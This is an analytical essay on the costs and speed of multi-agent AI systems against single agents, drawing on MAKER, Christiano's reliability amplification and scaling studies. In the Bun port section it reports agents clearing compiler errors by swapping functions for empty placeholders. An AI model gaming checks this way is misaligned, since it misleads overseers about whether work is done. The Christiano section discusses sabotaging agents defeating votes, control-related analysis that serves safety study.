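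The MAKER paper gives projected costs for the models it considered, but neither it nor Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement by the company whose lab led the work, gives the final bill or the running time. The shortest response the paper prints from the first round of voting, at 256 tokens, allows a rough lower limit. Three such responses for each of the puzzle's roughly one million moves come to about 800 million written tokens. That would cost $800 at $1 per million tokens and $8,000 at $10, before the cost of the instructions that every agent reads. If a unified agent solved the puzzle by writing a 500-token program, MAKER's overhead multiplier for tokens would be about 1.6 million.

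### Twelve days of waiting

MAKER can run the votes on each move in parallel, but it has to make the moves in sequence because each depends on the one before. At one second per move, the roughly one million moves of the twenty-disk puzzle take 12.1 days, however many machines vote. One second may be optimistic. At 100 tokens per second, a 256-token response takes 2.6 seconds, and the puzzle would take about a month.

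The depth-6 tree has slightly more pieces than this puzzle but would finish in 26 minutes. A million small steps might therefore take half an hour or several weeks, depending on how they are connected.

A project can reduce waiting by using more compute. In the example with *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, asking for four votes at once leaves about 4% of steps needing a second round. Asking for six reduces that to about 0.15%, but it uses 50% more compute and saves less than half a day, which is less than faster responses would save.

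In this puzzle, though, the experimenters knew every intermediate position in advance, so they estimated error rates by sending the model large batches of steps from all over the puzzle. A project doing original work would not know step 500,000's starting point until it had finished step 499,999.

### What the puzzle made easy

Each of MAKER's agents had instructions to move disk 1 clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve disk 1. The agents didn't have to work out how to divide the problem or what to do next. Cognizant accurately describes the achievement as flawless execution of a known plan.

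Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version that plans its own steps, testing it on multiplying five- and six-digit numbers, which language models do badly without tools. One set of agents proposes ways to split a problem in two, another set votes on the proposals, and the system repeats this for each half. More agents then propose and vote on ways to combine the results. The system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones, but these problems take far fewer than a million steps, and a calculator can solve them.

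With *k* = 3, this version generates five proposals for each split and needs at least three votes to choose between them, then does the same for the combined answer. A node that would otherwise make two calls makes at least 16, and a node at the bottom makes at least eight instead of one. If all the calls were of similar length, checking a depth-6 tree this way would raise its token use eightfold, from 5.6 billion to about 45 billion, even if a lead of 3 is enough.

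The vote also relied on matching answers exactly and on the model making different mistakes in different attempts. Both mattered at step 10,241, which took 18 votes when most steps took three. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Two wrong answers moved disk 13 instead, apparently because the model read the list of disks from the wrong end. Both gave the same wrong move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for that move. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging wrong answers can never help the right one in a plurality vote. If the program had compared only the moves, the correct answer would have faced a single wrong answer with the combined votes of both.

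Voting makes a step less reliable when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by 4 gets the step right only 16% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 lowers that to less than 2%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, on such steps, the right answer's chance of winning a plurality vote falls toward zero as the number of voters grows. A long chain can therefore fail because of a single bad step, whatever the average success rate. Such a step is hard to find beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times, but a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any given step, such as step 10,241.

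Shared mistakes also limit how much adding voters helps. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if votes have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand-member committee's result is about as uncertain as that of ten independent voters. Accuracy still approaches 100% as the committee grows if shared influences never push members below a 50% chance of being right, but it levels off below that if they sometimes do.

A formula in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) allows an estimate of what this means for a long task. It treats each voter's error as the result of a private random factor and one that all the voters share, with correlation *ρ* between voters. For an infinitely large committee deciding by majority, the chance of being wrong is still

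Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.99 and *ρ* = 0.2, this comes to about one error in ten million, just enough for a 90% chance over a million steps. With *ρ* = 0.3 it is about one in 90,000, so a million steps would contain around eleven errors on average, and no number of votes would get the task done. Nobody has measured *ρ* for the kind of step a decisive project would involve, as far as these works show, and there is little reason to expect it to be as low as in a puzzle with uniform steps. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models to make the errors less alike.

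A reliable test, where one exists, costs much less than a vote. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected both wrong answers at step 10,241, because the rules forbid moving disk 13 there. (MAKER's format check only made sure that every disk appeared exactly once.) With a perfect test, the project repeats a step only when it fails, so if each attempt is right 99% of the time, it needs an average of 1.01 attempts per step instead of 4.1 votes. For a 90% chance of getting a million steps right, the test could miss only about one error in 100,000. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between MAKER's voting, which is random redundancy, and deterministic checks. Human reviewers are a third kind of check, with error rates and costs of their own.

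### Christiano's reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano worked on a related problem he called reliability amplification. He was concerned with agents that occasionally behave badly, rather than ones that occasionally make mistakes. Each time iterated amplification combines several agents into a more capable system, it also combines their chances of going wrong, so a tiny chance of failure can grow to near certainty after enough rounds.

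As a remedy, he proposed drawing three agents, letting them talk for a while, and having each propose an action. The agents then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the system picks one of the most-approved proposals at random. If each agent has a small chance *ε* of being bad, the probability that two or more of the three are bad is only about 3*ε*², or 0.03% for *ε* = 1%. When exactly one is bad, the two good agents have to recognise each other's proposals as good more often than chance.

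The arrangement uses three times the compute, plus more for the discussion, which also takes time each agent could have spent thinking about the problem. Christiano was unsure whether the arrangement could make up for this. He hoped that a few rounds of making the system more capable, followed by one of making it more reliable, would leave it better on both counts, and called this plausible but far from certain.

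He also identified problems that don't arise in the Towers of Hanoi. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can reduce the chance of a bad outcome below 1%. Real design work has many good answers, so it needs a way to judge whether two answers are equally acceptable, and that step can also go wrong.

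Voting on a sequence of decisions is even harder. Three good agents may have three different plans, and once the vote has picked the first move of one plan, the other two may not know how to continue it. Christiano thought the agents would have to build a shared plan that any of them could continue. MAKER achieves this with little extra work because each agent writes out the full position, and the next agent needs only that and the previous move.

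Christiano's scheme also needs the agents to be about equally able. At least one of the three is bad with probability about 3*ε*, and if that one is much cleverer than the others, it can steer them towards a proposal whose flaw they can't see. This problem affects the safety case for decomposition more than its cost. Copies of one model that would all sabotage the same step under the same circumstances have perfectly correlated errors, so voting among them achieves nothing. Proponents of small steps can answer that an agent seeing one tiny piece of a task is unlikely to notice that the task is worth sabotaging, but that depends on the pieces revealing nothing about the whole.

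### Less regular work

*DIANOIA* (2026) describes a different method for programming and mathematics, where identical answers are rarer and agents often share mistakes. The agents review each other's answers against evidence, such as the result of running a program, instead of just counting votes. How much this helps depends on the evidence. Some programming tasks come with tests that settle whether an answer is right, and mathematics exercises allow partial checks, but many open-ended tasks have no outside check, so the possible gain there is small. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the reviewers err independently, so shared mistakes are still a problem when reviewers make them.

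Unified agents do better on long programming tasks than the compounding formula suggests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports results from MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research organisations Epoch and METR. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch and METR think a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The hardest tasks remained unsolved. Work of that length must involve many steps, and the model presumably got some of them wrong, but an agent can often find and fix programming errors by running the code.

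If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its own errors, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* = 0.99 and 10,000 steps, a 90% chance of success requires *r* to be about 99.9%. That rate is hard to reach, though repair is easier when a failing test points to the mistake, and a lower rate is enough when many of the remaining errors do no harm. Running the whole MirrorCode job four times would cost about $1,000, but the four programs would almost never match line by line, so a project would have to test them or have somebody read them to choose one.

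## How many more tokens do multi-agent systems use than a single agent?

On ordinary tasks such as web research, financial questions and programming, measured multi-agent systems mostly use two to five times as many tokens as a single agent. On the Towers of Hanoi, MAKER probably used over a million times as many tokens as an agent that could write a program would. Much of the difference comes from the size of the subtasks. The other systems usually split a task among a handful of agents that each do a substantial job, without voting on every step.

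Anthropic's multi-agent research system used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent on average, but the two averages cover whatever people happened to ask and weren't measured on the same questions. People presumably bring harder questions to the multi-agent system, so part of the difference may come from the questions rather than from splitting the work among agents.

Token use also varies widely around these averages. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic added rules about effort to the instructions. For a simple fact, the orchestrator should use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls (searches or other uses of outside software). For a direct comparison, it should use two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 calls in total. Complex research can take more than ten subagents.

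On the internal evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents directed by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. If the team used about 3.75 times as many tokens there too, it used about twice as many per point scored (3.75/1.902).

Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. A single agent runs out of room in its context, whereas a team can keep using tokens in separate contexts. Splitting the work therefore allows more thinking, rather than using more tokens for the same thinking. These results leave open how well a single agent would do if it could use as many tokens.

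The cut of up to 90% in research time is relative to Anthropic's own early agents, which searched for one thing at a time. A single agent could also use its tools in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how much time splitting the work among agents saved.

### A comparison on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tasks, tools and prompts. They first published results for 180 configurations and later extended this to 260, where a configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (Anthropic withdrew one model before they ran the last two). The five arrangements were:

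- **Single agent:** one agent works in a loop.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with each other over three rounds.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three subagents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the subagents, who can also message each other.

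The table gives their averages, except for the token multiplier, which follows from the two rows above it.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Successes per 1,000 tokens, as printed | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |
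| Token multiplier this implies | 1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The overhead row shows how many more turns each team took than the single agent, as a percentage, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The centralised team's 27.7 turns, for example, are 285% more than the single agent's 7.2. Kim and colleagues also describe these figures as token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's. This conflicts with their statement that every system had the same total of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per trial. If the total is fixed, extra turns only make each turn shorter, so the single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110.

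The reported successes per 1,000 tokens can't be right either. A system that solves 46.6% of its tasks with 4,800 tokens each has about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens, not 67.7. The ratios may still be sound if the same unit error affects the whole row. The centralised team solved almost as many tasks as the single agent but had 3.1 times fewer successes per token, so it must have used about 3.1 times as many tokens. Presumably this total, unlike the matched 4,800, includes everything the agents read. The centralised team most resembles Anthropic's system, and its multiplier is close to Anthropic's.

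The budgets also may not have matched closely. Kim and colleagues write that they gave the single agent proportionally more rounds to make up for working alone, but the settings they list allow it 10 steps, against 27 in total for the three debating agents and 45 for the centralised subagents. If those settings are right, the teams could take more steps than the single agent, and on average they still did no better.

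Error amplification is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their mistakes cause as they spread. It was 17.2 for the independent team, but the final results differed much less. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, or 1.18 times as many failures, while the other teams failed about as often as single agents. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict success after Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measurements.

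An orchestrator's checks reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of baseline cases, but in 8.3% of cases with a centralised team. Teams also made a new kind of mistake, in which agents misread messages or disagreed about who was doing what. The rate was 1.8% for centralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones.

### Why splitting helped with finance and hurt with crafting

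The averages hide very different results on the six benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are relative changes from the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across websites) | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9.2%) | (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (+5.6%) | (−11%) |
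| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (+1.7%) | (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2.1%) | (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39.1%) | (−70.0%) |

To answer a financial question about a merger, one subagent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The single agent searched for these things one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked at enough.

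A single agent takes three turns to make a diorite wall in Minecraft. It looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to make the wall. Only the third agent had useful work, because the recipe lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

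Whether an agent needs the output of one piece before it can start the next explains the teams' performance better than Kim and colleagues' complexity rating does. They rate each benchmark from 0 to 1, but finance and crafting score almost the same, at 0.407 and 0.419, and the rating partly depends on how badly the teams did. Anthropic likewise warns that multi-agent systems like its own are a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies, such as most programming.

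For a project that can recognise a correct answer and retry until it gets one, the relevant measure is tokens per success. In finance, the centralised team would use about 1.7 times as many tokens as a single agent for each correct answer, because it used three times the tokens per attempt but succeeded much more often. In PlanCraft, where the team succeeded 28.2% of the time, it would use about 6.3 times as many for each object. These are rough estimates, since Kim and colleagues measured one average token ratio for each arrangement and applied it to every benchmark.

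They also found that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. With *n* agents, the number of turns is roughly

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

This gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, nearly 22 times the single agent's 7.2. The formula comes from average results for small teams, so it may not hold even for ten agents. The number of turns wouldn't necessarily grow this way in a tree of consultations. Each node exchanges messages only with the node above and the nodes below, so a larger tree doesn't add to the number of nodes each one communicates with.

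### How firm is the 45% threshold?

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain and the agents still have to coordinate. They call this their most robust finding, but their own checks don't support it very well.

The threshold comes from a regression with 20 parameters. The benefit of more agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and a second coefficient of −0.236 reduces this benefit as the single agent's score rises. The two effects cancel when that score is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 in standardised units, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which includes zero, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

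The second coefficient initially had a *p*-value of 0.004. But the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the *p*-value rose to 0.105, and they describe such results as directional patterns. The coefficient for the single agent's score on its own remained significant after the correction (*p* = 0.004). It is positive, which means, unsurprisingly, that all the systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. It doesn't show that extra agents become less useful.

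The individual benchmarks give the threshold some support. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each score came from only 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 percentage points. Workbench doesn't fit the threshold, since debating teams did slightly better than a single agent that already solved 62.9% of the tasks.

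The same regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back. For three newer models, it predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best, but the hybrid never came first. The advice to try a single agent first seems sound, but 45% is too uncertain to use as a cut-off.

### Do better models need fewer agents?

Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. The best team scored 48% to 50% with each model. Working alone, GPT-5.2 scored 45% and the two Gemini models 36% and 34%, so a team added 3 percentage points to the strongest single agent and 14 to each of the others. Each best team was picked from four on 100 tasks, so luck will inflate its score a little. In a test of team size, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents, while debating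 teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. Both results suggest that a better agent gains less from working in a team, though the other agents still use tokens.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require several facts in succession. Both had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning before it answers. One team worked through ordered steps and passed messages forward, one split the question into parallel subtasks, and one debated. The scores below are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

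| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, none of the systems can do useful reasoning. From 500 tokens on, the single agent has the highest average, although many of the individual differences are within statistical error. The parallel-subtask system, which is the closest to decomposed cognition, scores lower with 10,000 tokens than the single agent does with 1,000. Within this range, no increase in its tokens would let it match the single agent.

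The teams probably used more tokens relative to the single agent than the table suggests. The budgets leave out the instructions and messages that each agent has to read. They are also upper limits, and Gemini models working alone stopped well short of them. On one set of questions with a 1,000-token limit, the single Gemini agent wrote roughly half as much visible reasoning as the team that worked through ordered steps. Tran and Kiela also ran several generations of Gemini without a limit. Better models improved both arrangements, but the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead, and the gap did not clearly change.

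Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, combined each of three small teams into a single agent by rewriting each team member's role as a skill, a written procedure that the single agent can follow. For instance, a team with a decomposer, a solver and a verifier became one model call that does all three jobs in order. This cut token use by 54% on average, so the original teams used about 2.2 times as many tokens as the single agents. Running time fell by about half, and average accuracy stayed about the same.

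The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, on easy benchmarks. On the programming benchmark, Li only checked whether the code was syntactically valid, and both versions scored 100%. The model chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to about 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from a library of 200. Skills with similar descriptions caused much of the difficulty, and sorting the skills into categories helped. An agent that replaced a large organisation of specialists might therefore need to choose skills in stages, even if it did the work itself.

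Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Many such studies compare a team with a single attempt by a single agent, although that agent could have used the team's tokens to make several attempts and take a vote. A team beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared when the single agent could vote over several attempts. Across all 474 comparisons with a voting or budget-matched single agent, the team wasn't ahead in 74%. Most of the nine studies set out to test claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, so the 74% shouldn't be taken as the failure rate of teams in general.

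All these comparisons use systems older than the best ones available in late 2026. The evidence suggests that a rival with a strong model would lose little by running it as a single agent on tasks that fit into one context, so a single agent will often be the baseline for the overhead multiplier.

### What isolated contexts lose

Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason why splitting a task loses information. Let *C* be the full context, and let *M* be a message that some agent writes from it for another agent. Anybody who has *C* could write *M* too, and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it. The best possible reader of *C* therefore makes no more errors than the best possible reader of *M*:

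*P*(error | *C*) ≤ *P*(error | *M*)

This holds for ideal readers. A real model might make better use of a good one-page summary than of the thousand pages it came from, and using tokens to talk to other agents might help it think. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes a similar point about a related theorem, which alone doesn't settle whether a team or a single agent does better with the same number of tokens.

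*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) was an early study that used isolated contexts to make models' reasoning more honest. A model split a question into subquestions, answered each in a fresh context, and combined the answers. A model that can't see the original question is less able to bend a subanswer towards a conclusion it already favours. The written reasoning became a more faithful account of how the model reached its answers, but the method kept only some of the accuracy that models gain by reasoning step by step in a single context. The models were much weaker than today's, but proposals for decomposed cognition still involve trading some performance for reasoning that people can inspect.

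To study how information gets lost, Tran and Kiela examined 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right as a single agent but wrong as a team working through ordered steps. The correct answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning 42.7% of the time and in the team's 18.6% of the time. The team considered more possibilities but drifted away from the question, and in 23 cases it wrote down the correct answer but left it out of its final answer. In 72 other questions the team was right and the single agent was wrong, often because the single agent hadn't considered enough possibilities.

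Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a much harder case, in which no agent has enough information to solve the problem alone, so the agents have to share what they know. Five agents choose one of four candidates. They all see the same four criteria, which favour a wrong candidate. Each agent also sees two of six other criteria, which favour the right one.

| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
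| One agent sees all the criteria | 92.5% | 777 |
| Five agents see parts and debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Agents see parts and vote 30 times without talking | 1.0% | 23,002 |

The debating agents used 30 times as many tokens and did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the problems. Voting did even worse, because the way the task was split led most agents to the same mistake.

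The test was designed so that isolating agents would lower their scores, and its main model was small, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A larger reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, did no better when the evidence was split. On 50 problems it scored 0%, compared with 100% when it had all the evidence. Frontier models would probably share their information more reliably. A careful designer would also give each agent the facts it needs, but would have to know in advance which facts matter to which piece of the work.

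Isolation can help when the full context is hard to use. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens their agents had to read with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the team working through ordered steps was clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Anthropic's advice to use teams when the information exceeds a single context is consistent with this. A design as large as the space telescope would certainly exceed it, so using a single context may not be realistic for the biggest jobs.

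### Why work split for checking could cost more

The measured token counts include few of the tokens needed to split work into small pieces and check each one. The systems' builders made the pieces as large as they found convenient, and the most thorough checker in the experiments by Kim and colleagues was one orchestrator reviewing the work of three subagents.

Merging the agents into one wouldn't rescue the proposal either. It would save tokens, but the project would lose the properties it split the work to get. Li shows that a team can become a single agent only if its steps can run in sequence, its agents share their whole history, and they all use the same model. Debates, independent attempts and agents with private information don't meet these conditions. MAKER's voting needs independent attempts, and the safety argument for decomposition partly depends on agents not seeing the whole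 task.

Suppose a single agent needs 100,000 tokens for a job, 20,000 of background and 80,000 of writing. Splitting the job into 500 pieces, each with a 2,000-token brief and 160 tokens of writing, would use about 1.08 million tokens with one attempt per piece and 3.24 million with three.

The multiplier depends on how one counts the single agent's tokens, because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If the agent starts with 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per step, the model processes 99,000 tokens at the 80th step and 4.76 million over all 80 steps. Sellers often charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, so the last row of the table assumes that repeated text, including the briefs that repeated attempts share, costs a tenth as much as new text.

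| How repeated reading counts | Unified agent's tokens | Multiplier, one attempt | Multiplier, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all for the unified agent | 100,000 | 10.8 | 32 |
| In full | 4.84 million | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| At a tenth of the price | 574,000 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Small contexts can therefore save tokens on a long job, depending on how the tokens are counted. The saving is real only if each 2,000-token brief contains all the information its piece depends on, which the agents with split evidence lacked. Someone also has to write the briefs. An orchestrator writing all 500 from scratch would use another million tokens, nearly as many as the pieces use in one attempt, and it would have to understand the whole job well enough to know what to put in them.

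## Does splitting the work save or cost calendar time?

Splitting saves calendar time if enough pieces can run at once to make up for the time spent dividing the work and putting it back together. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, gave the usual formula for the limit in 1967. If a fraction *q* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* agents share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

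1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*)

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours have to happen in sequence:

| Agents | Hours | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

If ten hours of a 100-hour job must be done sequentially, those ten hours remain however many agents join in, so the job can never go more than ten times faster. If half the job is sequential, it can't go more than twice as fast.

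The formula leaves out any work that splitting adds. If briefs, repeated attempts and checks triple the parallel part from 90 hours of agent time to 270, the job takes 12.7 hours with 100 agents instead of 10.9. But five extra hours of planning and assembly delay the job by five hours, however many agents work on it.

Extra agents can also be used to do more work in the same time, as Gustafson's law describes. Voting on every step is an example, as long as the votes run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses this law alongside Amdahl's and suggests that the sequential fraction of AI-assisted work is the part that needs new human thinking. Its simulations are based on that assumption and don't test it.

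### How close do real teams get to the limit?

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of language models follow Amdahl's law. Teams of one to five agents worked on sets of 20 small programming tasks. In the most parallel sets, 18 of the 20 tasks were independent. In the mixed sets, 10 formed a chain, and in the most sequential sets, 16 depended on each other. Every agent in a team used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

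When the experimenters assigned the tasks beforehand, teams on the most parallel task sets typically finished about 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Amdahl's law limits the speedup on those sets to 1.8 times for two agents, rising to 3.6 times for five. Claude's teams came close to this limit, while the other two models' teams fell short. On the most sequential sets, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

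Teams that chose their own tasks were usually slower than a single agent. Their median speedup across all the sets was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned tasks. Agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files, started functions before the code they relied on existed, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. These teams failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the assigned teams. However, a fast agent on these teams could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached, whereas teams with fixed assignments waited longer for their slowest member.

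The experimenters knew which tasks depended on which, so they could divide them sensibly. A project doing new work would have to discover these dependencies, and the time this took would add to the sequential part of the work.

### Brooks's law and the size of the team

Frederick Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people already busy with it, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. That is 10 pairs for a team of five, 45 for ten and 2,016 for 64.

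If everyone talks only to a coordinator, a team of 64 needs just 63 links. But the coordinator then has to handle every message, which can also cause delays.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar effect in AI agents. They had teams build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The teams had between 1 and 32 agents in the roles of product manager, architect, engineer and project manager, and all of them used the same Kimi model. Wu and colleagues describe three regimes:

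- **Parallel gain:** in small teams, each added agent lowers the number of tokens used per agent.
- **Balance:** tokens per agent reach their minimum. This happened at eight agents for five of the applications, at six for the ticket-booking site, and at about eight for the other two.
- **Coordination-dominated:** in larger teams, tokens per agent rise again.

Wu and colleagues measured tokens in this experiment, not time, so their results don't show that eight agents are the fastest team. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so the eight-agent team used more than a single agent. Tokens per agent would be a fair proxy for time only if all the agents worked continuously and at the same speed. If some wait for others, a team can use fewer tokens per agent and still finish later.

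They did measure time in a second experiment, which compared Claude Code, a coding agent, with a coordinator-led team. The team averaged 214.5 seconds on five applications and Claude Code averaged 159.7, with nearly the same number of tokens. The team completed slightly more of the required functions, 85.7% against 82.0%. Most of the time difference comes from one inventory application, which took the team 463 seconds and Claude Code 225. Without it, the team was only about 6% slower. These programs were only a few hundred lines long, so the results are weak evidence about large projects. Turn counts, such as the nearly fourfold increase that Kim and colleagues found for centralised teams, don't establish how long the work takes either, because turns can overlap.

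### The port of Bun

The best-documented large build is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, while Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he ported its 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. He used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and he was the only engineer supervising them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, which suggests that the port is in use.

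Sumner made the work parallel by keeping the old program's structure, so that each of the 1,448 Zig files could become a Rust file without anyone redesigning the whole. He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. With the guide and the table, agents translating different files could make consistent choices without consulting each other.

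One agent translated each file, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

About two minutes into the full run, some agents ran commands that hid or discarded other agents' unfinished changes. Giving each agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies, assigned 16 agents to each, and banned those commands.

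Sumner's hourly log records about 796,000 new lines on 4 May alone, the first full day. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the whole draft took about two days. None of the first day's code worked at that point. The agents still had to resolve circular dependencies, which revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, and then get the tests to pass. Windows was the last platform to pass, on 11 May, and he merged the port on 14 May. Even if the agents had written the first day's code instantly, the port would have taken about ten days.

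Agents also did the repairs in parallel, each taking a group of errors or a failing test. But each round of repairs had to wait for the results of the last one. Rebuilding a large Rust program takes minutes, so Sumner didn't let agents run the compiler whenever they liked. Anthropic's guide to such migrations (2026) recommends letting a single process do all the rebuilding during testing. That process collects the agents' fixes, rebuilds once and reruns the affected tests. Some of the delay arose because Sumner had forgotten to pay for a faster disk, and one slow search could freeze the machine for minutes.

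### What checked the port, and what it cost

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. At one point, agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

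The complete test suite passed on every platform before the merge, but users and developers later found 19 new faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a debugging check from the finished program, as it is supposed to, and this also removed a necessary operation inside the check.

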